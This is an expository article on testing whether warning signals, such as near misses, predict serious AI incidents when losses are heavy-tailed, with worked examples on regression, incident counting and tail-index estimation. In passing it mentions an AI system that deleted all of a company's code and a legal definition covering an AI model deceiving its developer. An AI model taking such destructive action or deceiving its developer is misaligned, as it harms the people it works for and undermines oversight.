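# Testing whether warning signals predict serious AI incidents when losses are heavy-tailed

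## What it means for a signal to predict serious incidents

A leading indicator is a quantity that people measure before an outcome and propose as a warning of it. In the 1980s, the US Federal Highway Administration published guidelines for judging road safety by counting conflicts between road users (Li, Shahane et al., *From Lagging to Leading*, 2026). Conflicts happen far more often than crashes, and engineers reasoned that places with many conflicts would also have more crashes. Operators of AI systems likewise see many more small failures than grave ones, so to act before a grave failure, they have to decide which small ones to watch.

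A warning signal is useful only if worse outcomes follow it than would be expected without it. To check this, an analyst compares past readings of the signal with the harm that followed and estimates how strongly the two are related. The usual tools, regression and the t-test, work well when no single observation dominates the record, but in records of harm, one event can outweigh all the others combined. Statisticians call such data heavy-tailed. In bad cases, the underlying distribution has infinite variance, and the usual tools depend on that variance being finite.

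### Incidents and near misses

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

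A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car's software sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) and adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

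Sources differ on whether near misses count as incidents. The OECD classes them as "hazards", while Wei and Heim count them as incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly press-reported cases, also includes them. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) counted more than 1,200 incidents "of harm or near misses" in the database. The OECD's distinction is better for testing warning signals, because a persistent fault will produce near misses month after month. If near misses count as incidents, last month's near misses will seem to predict this month's incidents even if they have no connection with harm. From here on, "incident" therefore means realised harm.

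### Severity, and where "serious" begins

Severity is the amount of harm an incident causes, measured in a stated unit. For fraud the unit is money. Wei and Heim cite a $25.6 million scam committed with the help of general-purpose AI. For crashes the unit might be injuries. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that, of the Waymo crashes companies and officials had logged in Los Angeles County in 2026 by early October, just over 80% caused no apparent injury, about 15% caused possible injuries, and under 1% caused a suspected serious injury. In most records, most incidents are similarly minor, and the few most severe ones account for much of the harm.

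*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes many people from the insurance trade, says that the upper bound of severity for AI agents appears to be rising. It contrasts the refund policies that chatbots invented in 2022 with the wrongful death suits of 2025. Such cases show that larger losses now occur, but a statistical test depends on how quickly the chance of a loss falls as its size grows, and the cases don't show that rate.

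A serious incident is one whose severity passes a threshold. The analyst has to fix that threshold before looking at the results, because otherwise it is easy to adjust it until the signal looks good. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several legal definitions that could supply one. The EU's AI Act lists kinds of harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage. The final version replaced those numbers with California's definition, which also covers some cases where an AI model deceives its developer and raises the risk of catastrophe without yet harming anyone. Including those cases counts near misses as serious incidents, and a threshold in dollars or casualties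 is much easier to test against.

### Exposure

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". For driverless cars, the natural unit of exposure is the mile. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week when the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began looking into how its cars behaved around school buses in October 2025.

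Raw counts mislead when exposure changes. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 because more of its cars were on the road, but Enrico reports that the company's crash rate fell from 57 per million miles in 2023 to under six in 2026.

Chatbot use is harder to count than miles, so Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate exposure from partial data. Their unit of exposure was a conversation in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and they defined such a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages the user or fails to discourage them. They estimate that harmful conversations grew from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all such conversations grew from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. These figures extrapolate from OpenAI's published data to the whole industry, and the uncertainty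 is large. When the researchers allowed for errors in their inputs, they gave a weight of only 59% to the interpretation that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

When a system is used more, near misses and losses both tend to increase. A warning signal such as the number of near misses can therefore appear to predict losses merely because both rise with exposure, the amount the system is used.

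### Leading indicators in practice

Waymo tried to use near misses with school buses as a warning. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in October 2025 the company's engineers were analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses with the stop arm out, and they found a fault from an August software release. Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. No collision had occurred. A year later, Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reported that NHTSA was examining whether the fix had been adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of came after November 2025.

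The near misses had pointed to a real fault, and more near misses followed. But the recall report includes no collisions, so it cannot show whether the rate of passes predicts injuries to children. A good signal can also look like a false alarm in the record, because engineers who respond to it may repair the fault before it causes harm.

Ordinary traffic offers far more data. Li and colleagues compared hard braking detected through Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes on stretches of road in California and Virginia. Hard braking showed up on 18 times as many stretches as crashes did. After adjusting for vehicle miles, road type and other features, they found that stretches with more hard braking had higher crash rates in both states. The link was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02.

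*Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, argues that near-miss measures can reliably rank situations by risk but not estimate how large the risk is, because their correlation with crashes varies with context, threshold and study design. Many encounters in which two vehicles come within 1.5 seconds of colliding end safely.

The braking study has another limitation, which its authors acknowledge. The braking data came from September 2025 and the crash data from the several years before. The study therefore shows that dangerous roads have both, which helps in choosing roads to repair, but not that a rise in braking comes before a rise in crashes.

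### The predictive regression

To test for advance warning, the analyst has to build the order of events into the equation. The standard form is the predictive regression:

y(t) = a + b·x(t−1) + u(t)

Here t numbers the periods, say months. The outcome y(t) is the harm in month t, and x(t−1) is the indicator's reading in the month before. The constant a is the expected harm when the indicator reads zero, and b is the extra harm expected for each additional unit of the indicator. The error u(t) includes everything else that affects the outcome. If b is zero, last month's reading does not help forecast this month's expected harm.

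A non-zero b would not prove that the indicator causes the harm. Near misses and losses may share a cause, and an operator could suppress the near misses without addressing that cause. This hardly affects forecasting, but it is important when deciding what to fix.

Least squares is the usual way to estimate a and b. It picks the line that makes the sum of squared errors, Σ[y(t) − a − b·x(t−1)]², as small as possible. With x̄ and ȳ for the averages of the indicator and the outcome, the solution is

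b̂ = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²  and  â = ȳ − b̂·x̄

where each x is the reading from the month before its y. The hats mark estimates. Because errors enter as squares, a miss of 100 counts ten thousand times as much as a miss of 1.

In a four-month example, the previous month's near misses numbered 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the losses were $1 million, $3 million, $2 million and $6 million, respectively. The averages are 3 near misses and $3 million. The numerator is 14 and the denominator is 20, so b̂ is 0.7, which means each extra near miss is associated with $0.7 million more in losses the following month.

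Four months could produce a slope like that by luck. The standard error measures how far b̂ would typically stray from the true b if one could draw the record afresh many times:

SE = s / √Σ(x − x̄)²,  where s² = (sum of squared errors) / (n − 2)

and n is the number of months. In the example the squared errors add up to 4.2, so s² is 2.1 and the standard error is about 0.32. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, t = b̂/SE, here about 2.2. In the braking study the same ratio comes to about 3 for California and 11 for Virginia, so a weak link can still stand clear of chance when the data are plentiful.

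An analyst declares an effect when the absolute value of t exceeds a critical value c. For a test at the 5% level, c is 1.96 in a large sample, 2.10 with 20 months of data and 4.30 with four months. The t in the four-month example is well short of 4.30.

Two rates describe how good such a test is:

- False rejection rate = P(|t| > c) when b = 0. This is how often the test finds an effect that is not there, and at the 5% level it should be 5%.
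- Power = P(|t| > c) when b has some stated value other than zero. This is how often the test finds an effect of that size when it is really there.

In large, well-behaved samples, power depends on the size of the true effect relative to the standard error. If b is 2.8 standard errors from zero, the 5% test detects the effect about 80% of the time. If b is one standard error from zero, the test detects it only 17% of the time, so failing to find an effect is very weak evidence that there is none. These numbers assume that the t-statistic follows its textbook distribution, which requires the errors u(t) to meet certain conditions, including a finite variance.

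### The tail index

The simplest model of untamed losses is the Pareto law, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe incomes. If m is the smallest possible loss, the chance that a loss X exceeds some larger value x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index. A loss ten times as large is 10^α times as rare: 1,000 times at α = 3, about 32 times at α = 1.5 and only about six times at α = 0.8. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Real losses seldom follow a power law over their whole range, but many come close to it among the largest events, where α describes how quickly the probability falls as losses grow.

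The tail index also determines which averages exist. The k-th moment of X is the average of X to the power k, so the first moment is the mean, and the variance needs the second. Under the Pareto law the k-th moment equals α·m^k/(α − k) when k is smaller than α. When k is equal to α or larger, the integral behind the formula grows without limit and the moment is infinite. With a smallest loss of $1 million, the three cases look like this:

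| Tail index α | Mean ($ million) | Variance | Median ($ million) | Chance of a loss above $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.26 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1.5 | 3 | infinite | 1.59 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.8 | infinite | infinite | 2.38 | about 1 in 40 |

At α = 3 the mean and variance are finite, but the third moment, which measures how lopsided the losses are, is infinite. At α = 1.5 the variance is infinite as well, and at α = 0.8 so is the mean. An analyst can still average the recorded losses, but the average never converges, because sooner or later a new loss is large enough to raise it substantially.

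Real losses have finite variance because no company can lose more money than exists. But when that limit is far above any recorded loss, the data behave as if there were no limit.

### Mean, typical case, or chance of disaster

"Does the signal predict incidents?" can mean at least three things. It can ask about mean severity, the long-run average loss after a given reading of the signal. It can ask about typical severity, for which the median is the natural measure, since half the losses lie below it and half above. Or it can ask about the chance of a serious incident, P(X > s), where X is the loss and s is the threshold for a serious incident. Statisticians would call each of these a target quantity, meaning the quantity a test is about.

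A signal can predict any one of the three without predicting the other two. In this invented table, every month has exactly one incident, and an incident is serious if its loss exceeds $100 million. The first row shows losses over 100 months that follow no warning, and each of the other rows shows losses over 100 months that follow a warning from signal A, B or C.

| Months that follow | Losses over 100 months | Mean ($ million) | Median ($ million) | Chance of a serious incident |
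|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 99 of $2 million, 1 of $200 million | 3.98 | 2 | 1% |
| Signal A | 99 of $2 million, 1 of $1,000 million | 11.98 | 2 | 1% |
| Signal B | 99 of $3 million, 1 of $101 million | 3.98 | 3 | 1% |
| Signal C | 98 of $2 million, 2 of $101 million | 3.98 | 2 | 2% |

Signal A triples the mean loss without changing the median or the chance of a serious incident, because serious incidents after it are larger but no more frequent. Signal B raises the median monthly loss by half but leaves the mean and the chance of a serious incident unchanged. Signal C doubles the chance of a serious incident, but a study of means or medians would miss it.

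The right target depends on who will use the result. An insurer setting a premium needs the mean, whereas a regulator with a statutory threshold will care more about the chance of crossing it. The least-squares regression above estimates only the mean, which is a problem when the tail is heavy. When α is below 1, the mean doesn't exist. When α is between 1 and 2, the mean exists, but the variance that the usual standard error relies on is infinite. The median and the chance of passing a threshold exist at every α, but that alone doesn't justify switching to them. A test of the median is about ordinary months, so it may be of little use to someone worried about catastrophe.

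### Twenty months of losses

A small invented data set illustrates the difficulty. A company runs an AI system for 20 months and records its total incident losses each month, in millions of dollars, which serve here as a proxy for severity. It also has an alarm that is either on or off each month. Ten of the months follow a month with the alarm off, and ten follow a month with it on. Within each group, the losses are listed by size, not date.

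| Alarm in the month before | Losses ($ million) | Mean ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 2.4 |
| On | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12, 400 | 44.4 |

In the predictive regression, x(t−1) is 1 if the alarm was on and 0 if it was off. Least squares then sets â to the mean of the "off" months and b̂ to the difference between the "on" and "off" means, so using the regression to check whether the alarm predicts losses amounts to comparing 2.4 with 44.4.

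## Building the data set: incidents, severity, exposure and timing

The losses in the 20-month example were given. With real incidents, an analyst must first decide what counts as one incident, which incidents to include, how large each one was and which month it belongs to. Any of these decisions can create a false predictive relation or hide a real one.

### The unit of analysis

A row of data can describe an incident, a month, or one company in one month. The predictive regression needs rows that describe periods, because a file that lists only incidents leaves out the months when a warning came and no incident followed. Without those months, almost any common warning will appear to predict incidents.

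Researchers still have to count the incidents within each period, and it is often unclear where one incident ends and another begins. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) give examples from their own editing in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. One entry covers a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Another covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one per family.

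Counting harms instead of database entries can greatly change a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for harmful chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When they counted the harms within those entries, the total rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries summarised large numbers of cases. In the OECD's incident monitor, after removing duplicates and summaries, they found one case for 2024 and three for 2025, with four harms among those three.

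How incidents are counted also affects the tail of the loss distribution. Suppose a software fault costs 500 customers $1 million each. Counting it as one incident puts a $500 million loss far out in the tail, while counting it as 500 incidents produces no loss above $1 million. Splitting the fault this way also exaggerates the evidence. If a warning happened to precede the fault, 500 rows will count in the warning's favor, and a standard error that treats them as independent will be about 22 times too small (the square root of 500).

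It is therefore safer to group losses that share a cause. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues point out that the EU's digital resilience rules for finance, known as DORA, already require firms to combine related IT incidents with the same root cause. But grouping too broadly, such as merging a year of harmful chatbot conversations into one incident, removes the monthly timing that a signal is meant to predict.

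Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for choosing the unit, which is to count harmful events per period among specified subjects, given a specified opportunity for harm. For the school buses, this might mean counting how many Waymo cars that meet a bus with its stop arm out drive past it each month. Each such meeting is an opportunity for harm, so the number of meetings is the exposure measure.

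### The inclusion rule

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The company published its first account five days later. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026; the $8b is in Singapore dollars) reports that the hackers compromised two engineers' computers through a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, then used a third engineer's computer to take the money. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they used a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) also reports the use of the AI tool.

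Whether the Binance theft counts as an AI incident depends on the inclusion rule. The OECD's definition covers harm that the use of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to, which is broad enough to include the theft. A rule limited to malfunctions would probably exclude it, because the FBI and the US Secret Service blame North Korean hackers (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). A third rule could include only harm that would not have happened without the AI. The security executive Ori Segal argued that the AI tool was the only novelty and that the other steps needed no AI (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). Paeth and colleagues warn that such questions may be unanswerable, since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

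The theft is about 246 times as large as the $25.6 million scam that Wei and Heim cite. Suppose that the 20-month example covered a whole industry, and that a loss of this size fell in one of its months:

| Treatment of the $6,300 million loss | Mean after alarm off ($ million) | Mean after alarm on ($ million) | Slope b̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2.4 | 44.4 | +42 |
| Included, alarm off the month before | 632.4 | 44.4 | −588 |
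| Included, alarm on the month before | 2.4 | 674.4 | +672 |

An analyst has to set the rule before seeing where the theft falls, because otherwise they can choose whether the result is positive or negative. When one event is both disputed and this large, readers need the results with and without it.

### Press reports and mandatory reports

Which incidents get recorded also depends on who has to report them. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision within ten days, whereas the AI Incident Database relies mostly on the press. Abraham, Chen and colleagues compared the two sources month by month in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). They give the overlap as 85 months, although their stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

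The database had at most four vehicle incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% that chance alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses the gain over chance as a share of the largest possible gain:

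κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Much of the disagreement comes from the 54% of shared months in which the database had no vehicle incidents, because the researchers never assigned the "no incidents" phase to the state's record. Over the database's full 128-month series, which starts in July 2014, 57% of months had no vehicle incidents.

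The mismatch arises partly because the state's reports cover all collisions during testing in California, while the database entries come from several jurisdictions and include Teslas under human supervision. The low correlation shows that monthly press counts are a poor measure of how often driverless cars collide, but given this difference, it doesn't show that the press misses serious crashes.

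A record this noisy can hide a real relation. Suppose near misses have a true correlation of 0.5 with the next month's mandatory collision count. If an analyst uses the database's count instead, and its errors are unrelated to near misses, the correlation shrinks to about 0.5 × 0.123, or 0.06. The analyst would need about 2,100 months of data, or more than 170 years, to detect a correlation that small 80% of the time.

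Selective press coverage can also create a correlation between near misses and incidents. Once a company is known for near misses, journalists may report minor accidents there that they would ignore elsewhere. Recorded incidents then rise after recorded near misses, even if the true accident rate hasn't changed.

### The severity scale

Even when severity is measured in money, reports of the same incident can differ. For the Binance theft, AsiaOne gives a loss of $6.3 billion, *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives $6.4 billion, and the FBI statement quoted in Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* gives only "more than $6 billion". The $100 million gap between the first two figures is about four times the total loss in the $25.6 million scam. Analysts should state whether losses are before or after recoveries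 and which date was used to value them in dollars. Using one convention for losses that follow a warning and another for the rest would create an artificial difference between the two groups.

Many AI incidents have no dollar figure, so databases use ratings. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates each incident on ten kinds of harm, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents. The ratings run from 0 to 5, where 1 to 5 are the levels of positive severity. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1 and only ten had a 5.

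Ratings from 1 to 5 always have finite variance. It is at most (5 − 1)²/4 = 4, which happens when half the ratings are 1 and half are 5. This holds however heavy the tail of the underlying losses is, because a loss of $200 million and a loss of $6.3 billion can both get a 5. In the earlier example, the one serious loss in 100 months was $200 million after no warning and $1,000 million after signal A. If both amounts earn a 5, the ratings are identical in the two cases and the signal seems useless. A t-test on ratings can be a sound test of the average rating, but rating the losses does not make their tail any less heavy.

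Giudici and colleagues treat the ratings as an order only, because nothing guarantees that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Other analysts assign numerical weights. Abraham and colleagues did so for the database's 75 vehicle incidents:

| Rating | Weight | Incidents | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 117 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 30 |
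| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted series trended upwards (p = 0.078). If there were no trend, a slope at least this far from zero would appear about 8% of the time. The plain count showed no trend (p = 0.775). The researchers read this as a possible shift towards more serious incidents, but the ratings are too weak to support that. They come from a field about national-security impact, and 96% of the incidents are rated negligible or minor. Neither the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 nor the fatal Uber crash of 2018 is rated severe. Of the three incidents rated "substantial", one involved the Waze navigation app during a wildfire and another involved allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software. The third was a crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

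The 75 incidents score 180 points in total. If the two fatal crashes had the top rating, they would score 100 points between them. Both happened in the first half of the series, so the higher ratings would pull the trend down and could erase its upward drift.

Severity scales can also miss whole kinds of harm. Gomez and colleagues applied a five-level scale to mass-produced sexual deepfakes and to psychological harm from chatbots. Both reached level 3 in several categories but never level 4, "severe", because the level descriptions did not cover distress or loss of dignity. A signal that predicted such harms would appear to predict nothing serious. Raters can also make a signal look more predictive than it is if they know that a warning preceded an incident and rate the incident higher for that reason, so it is best to keep the warnings from them.

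### The exposure measure

Near misses and losses both rise with use, so analysts usually divide each by exposure and study the rates. Abraham and colleagues had California mileage for December 2020 to November 2024. In that period, the database recorded 39 vehicle incidents and the cars drove 23.4 million test miles, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month. They suggest that the count stayed up because driving increased, not because it became more dangerous. But the fall in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274), and the incidents come from several jurisdictions, while the mileage covers only California.

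The unit of exposure has to match the hazard. If a robotaxi fleet doubles its mileage by adding motorway trips, it meets no more school buses than before. Illegal passes per mile will halve, although each car is just as likely to pass a stopped bus when it meets one. An analyst could mistake the lower rate for an improvement, or attribute it to whatever signal changed at the same time.

Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage, so Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Between February and September 2025 the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series, but the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the tools had become much more popular. They leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal or the tools' popularity had simply grown faster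 than the number of incidents.

Dividing near misses and incidents by the same exposure estimate can also create a spurious correlation between their rates. If an analyst undercounts use by half for several months, both rates double in those months, and one will seem to predict the other. Using separate exposure data for each rate reduces this danger.

When losses are heavy-tailed with a tail index α below 1, the typical total of n losses grows roughly as n to the power 1/α, which is faster than n. At α = 0.8, if miles driven and incidents both double, the typical total loss is multiplied by about 2.4, so the loss per mile rises by about 19% even though driving is no more dangerous. A near-miss count that grows with use could then seem to predict the loss per mile. Using the number of serious incidents per mile avoids this problem, because the expected number of losses above a fixed threshold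 grows in proportion to use.

### Event date and report date

The Binance operation began in June, the theft took place on 29 October, and the company gave its account on 3 November. A monthly record could place the incident in any of those three months. If the analyst chooses November, the warning reading used to predict the incident comes from October and may include alerts that the theft itself set off.

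For vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, the average delay between event and report was 170 days. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents rose by about 44% every 37 months when counted by event date, but declined when counted by report date. Event dates also contain errors. The researchers' severity analysis puts the Cruise dragging incident in January 2023, but elsewhere they date it to October. This nine-month error matches one of only three "substantial" incidents with the wrong reading of any signal.

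Records for recent months are also incomplete. Epidemiologists handle this by nowcasting, which means scaling up the latest counts to allow for late reports. If 40% of a month's incidents are usually on file by now and the file holds eight, the estimate for the month is 20. This corrects the count but can't show how large the 12 missing losses are, and in heavy-tailed data one of them may be larger than all the recorded losses combined.

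Reporting delays may also vary with severity. Sidhu and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Data downloaded just after the end of a month may therefore over-represent the most severe incidents. A warning issued that month would then seem to have preceded unusually severe harm.

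Indicators have report dates as well. After an accident, investigators often search old logs and find near misses that nobody had noticed. Adding these to the months when they happened makes the indicator rise before the accident, though no one could have seen the rise at the time. A fair test uses only the readings available on the forecast date.

### Changing media attention

In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. The company's collisions in California's mandatory record fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. But in the AI Incident Database, vehicle incidents were higher on average in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a spike in coverage. An analyst using press reports could have mistaken the suspension for a warning signal of more accidents.

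Attention can also affect both the predictor and the outcome in the regression. After one famous failure, journalists may look for near misses this month and for injuries the next. One count would then predict the other even if the true rates had not changed. Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for this in the deepfake data by adding Google searches for "deepfake" to their model. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance (p = 0.121).

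Adjusting for searches in the same month can remove part of the harm that the signal is meant to predict, because serious incidents cause people to search. It is better to measure the signal, the harm or both with sources that don't depend on the press, such as vehicle logs or mandatory reports.

### The lag

The lag is the time between the indicator's reading and the outcome. It should reflect how the harm develops and how much time an operator needs to respond. In the Binance case, a one-month lag would pair September's security alerts with October's loss. But the attackers' operation had been running since June, so a high reading in September could have reflected an attack already in progress. Detecting that attack would help a security team, but it wouldn't show that the alerts can forecast attacks that have not begun.

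A window that is too long can hide an effect. Uber suspended its driverless tests within nine days of the fatal crash in March 2018. When Abraham and colleagues compared the six months before the crash with the six months after, recorded risk had fallen because the later window included the suspension. Overlapping windows can exaggerate a warning's success. If the outcome for each month is the total loss over the next six months, a single $400 million loss appears in six consecutive rows, so a warning that stayed on throughout appears to have predicted six losses instead of one.

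Searching for the best lag can also produce a false positive. Abraham and colleagues tested whether delay explained the poor match between the database and California's reports by trying 13 lags, from six months earlier to six months later. The highest correlation was 0.199, at two months, and none was statistically significant. If the 13 tests were independent and there were no relation, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%.

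### Fixing the indicator and the threshold in advance

An analyst with three candidate indicators, three thresholds for a serious incident, four lags and two ways of dating incidents can run 72 tests. If no indicator has predictive value, about three or four tests should still be significant at the 5% level by chance. Publishing only those results would make a useless indicator look well supported.

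Thresholds are especially easy to adjust. When Abraham and colleagues moved the cut-off for their highest-risk phase to half a standard deviation above average, the share of months in that phase dropped from 30% to 10%. They also tuned the method that finds breaks in the vehicle series so that the breaks matched known events. That is reasonable for describing the past, but the match can't count as evidence that the method detects such events.

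Borrowing a threshold from a law removes the temptation, but laws differ enormously. Gomez and colleagues note that California's SB 53 refers to death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, whereas one of DORA's criteria is a financial impact above €100,000. The higher monetary threshold is roughly 10,000 times the lower. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8, about 1,600 would exceed the lower threshold for each one that exceeded the higher, and with α = 1.5 about a million would. A $1 billion threshold may leave nothing to analyse, while at €100,000 the test may mostly cover fairly ordinary losses.

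Before looking at the outcomes, the analyst should write down the unit, the inclusion rule, the severity scale, the exposure measure, the dating rule, the lag, the indicator and the threshold. Someone who has already explored the data can still commit to these choices and test them on data from later months, but the test may take years when serious incidents are rare.

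## Judging whether the variance is infinite

Any finite set of losses has a finite variance. In the 20-month example, the variance is about 7,865, or about 7.7 without the $400 million month. Neither figure can establish whether the underlying variance is infinite, because that depends on losses larger than any in the record. An analyst has to estimate how quickly losses become rarer as they grow and assume that the pattern continues beyond the data. For a power-law tail, the variance is infinite if the tail index α is below 2, so the analyst has to judge whether it is.

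### The survival plot

The simplest check is a plot. For each loss, the analyst works out what share of all losses are at least that large, and plots this share against the size of the loss, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. Under the Pareto law,

log P(X > x) = α·log m − α·log x

so the points should fall on a straight line with slope −α.

In the 20 months, 20% of the losses are at least $6 million, 10% are at least $12 million and 5% are at least $400 million. The share halves as the loss doubles from $6 million to $12 million, which is a slope of −1 on a log-log plot. It halves again only when the loss grows 33-fold, to $400 million, which is a slope of about −0.2, so no single straight line fits both ranges.

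Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, estimate α by fitting a least-squares line to the largest losses:

log(rank − ½) = a − α·log(size)

The largest loss has rank 1, and subtracting ½ reduces the bias in small samples. For the four largest of the 20 monthly losses, this gives an α of 0.42, mainly because of the loss of 400.

The plot can be misleading because its points are not independent. Each share includes all the larger losses, so the points line up more neatly than independent points would. Many distributions without a power-law tail also look straight over a short range.

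### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator needs no line. The analyst picks a threshold u, takes the k losses above it, and averages the logarithms of their ratios to u:

1/α̂ = (1/k)·Σ ln(X/u)

In the 20 months, the losses above a threshold of $5 million are $6 million, $8 million, $12 million and $400 million. The logarithms of their ratios to the threshold are 0.18, 0.47, 0.88 and 4.38. These average 1.48, so α̂ is about 1/1.48, or 0.68.

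If the tail is exactly Pareto, each logarithm follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, and 2α times their sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. With four exceedances, a chi-squared variable of this kind lies between 2.18 and 17.53 in 95% of samples. The logarithms sum to 5.91, so dividing both limits by 2 × 5.91 gives a 95% interval for α of about 0.18 to 1.48.

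The whole interval for the tail index is below 2, which points to infinite variance. But the interval depends on the tail being Pareto, and four losses are too few to check that. Without the loss of 400, the estimate rises to about 1.96 and the interval runs from about 0.4 to 4.7, which allows for anything from an infinite mean to a finite variance.

Deleting the largest loss is too crude if the loss really happened. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, point out that reported cyber losses of $1 billion or more are often rounded, and that companies may never pay them in full. They therefore also use a trimmed Hill estimator, which ignores the exact size of the largest losses but keeps the fact that they were the largest. If the analyst trims the 400, the 12 counts twice:

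1/α̂ = [2·ln(12/5) + ln(8/5) + ln(6/5)] / 3 ≈ 0.80

This gives an α of about 1.25, with an interval of about 0.26 to 3.0. An analyst who is sure only that one month cost more than $12 million can't tell from these data whether the variance is infinite.

The Hill estimator returns a positive α for any data, even if the tail is not a power law. It also tends to overestimate α in small samples, which makes the tail look lighter than it is. With four exceedances from an exact Pareto tail, the average estimate is a third above the true α.

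### The generalised Pareto fit

The generalised Pareto distribution allows for tails that are not heavy. Under a result called the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, it approximates the losses above a high enough threshold for a very wide range of distributions. If y is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold u,

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξ·y/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale, and ξ is the extreme value index. When ξ is positive, α equals 1/ξ, so the variance is infinite if ξ is above ½ and the mean is infinite if ξ is above 1. The tail is exponential when ξ is zero. When ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss.

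Analysts usually fit β and ξ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed losses most probable. For the four exceedances above $5 million, this gives a ξ of about 2, so α is about 0.5. Without the $400 million loss, the likelihood favours a negative ξ, which means the tail has an upper limit. The Hill formula can't produce a negative ξ, and its estimate for the same three losses was 1.96.

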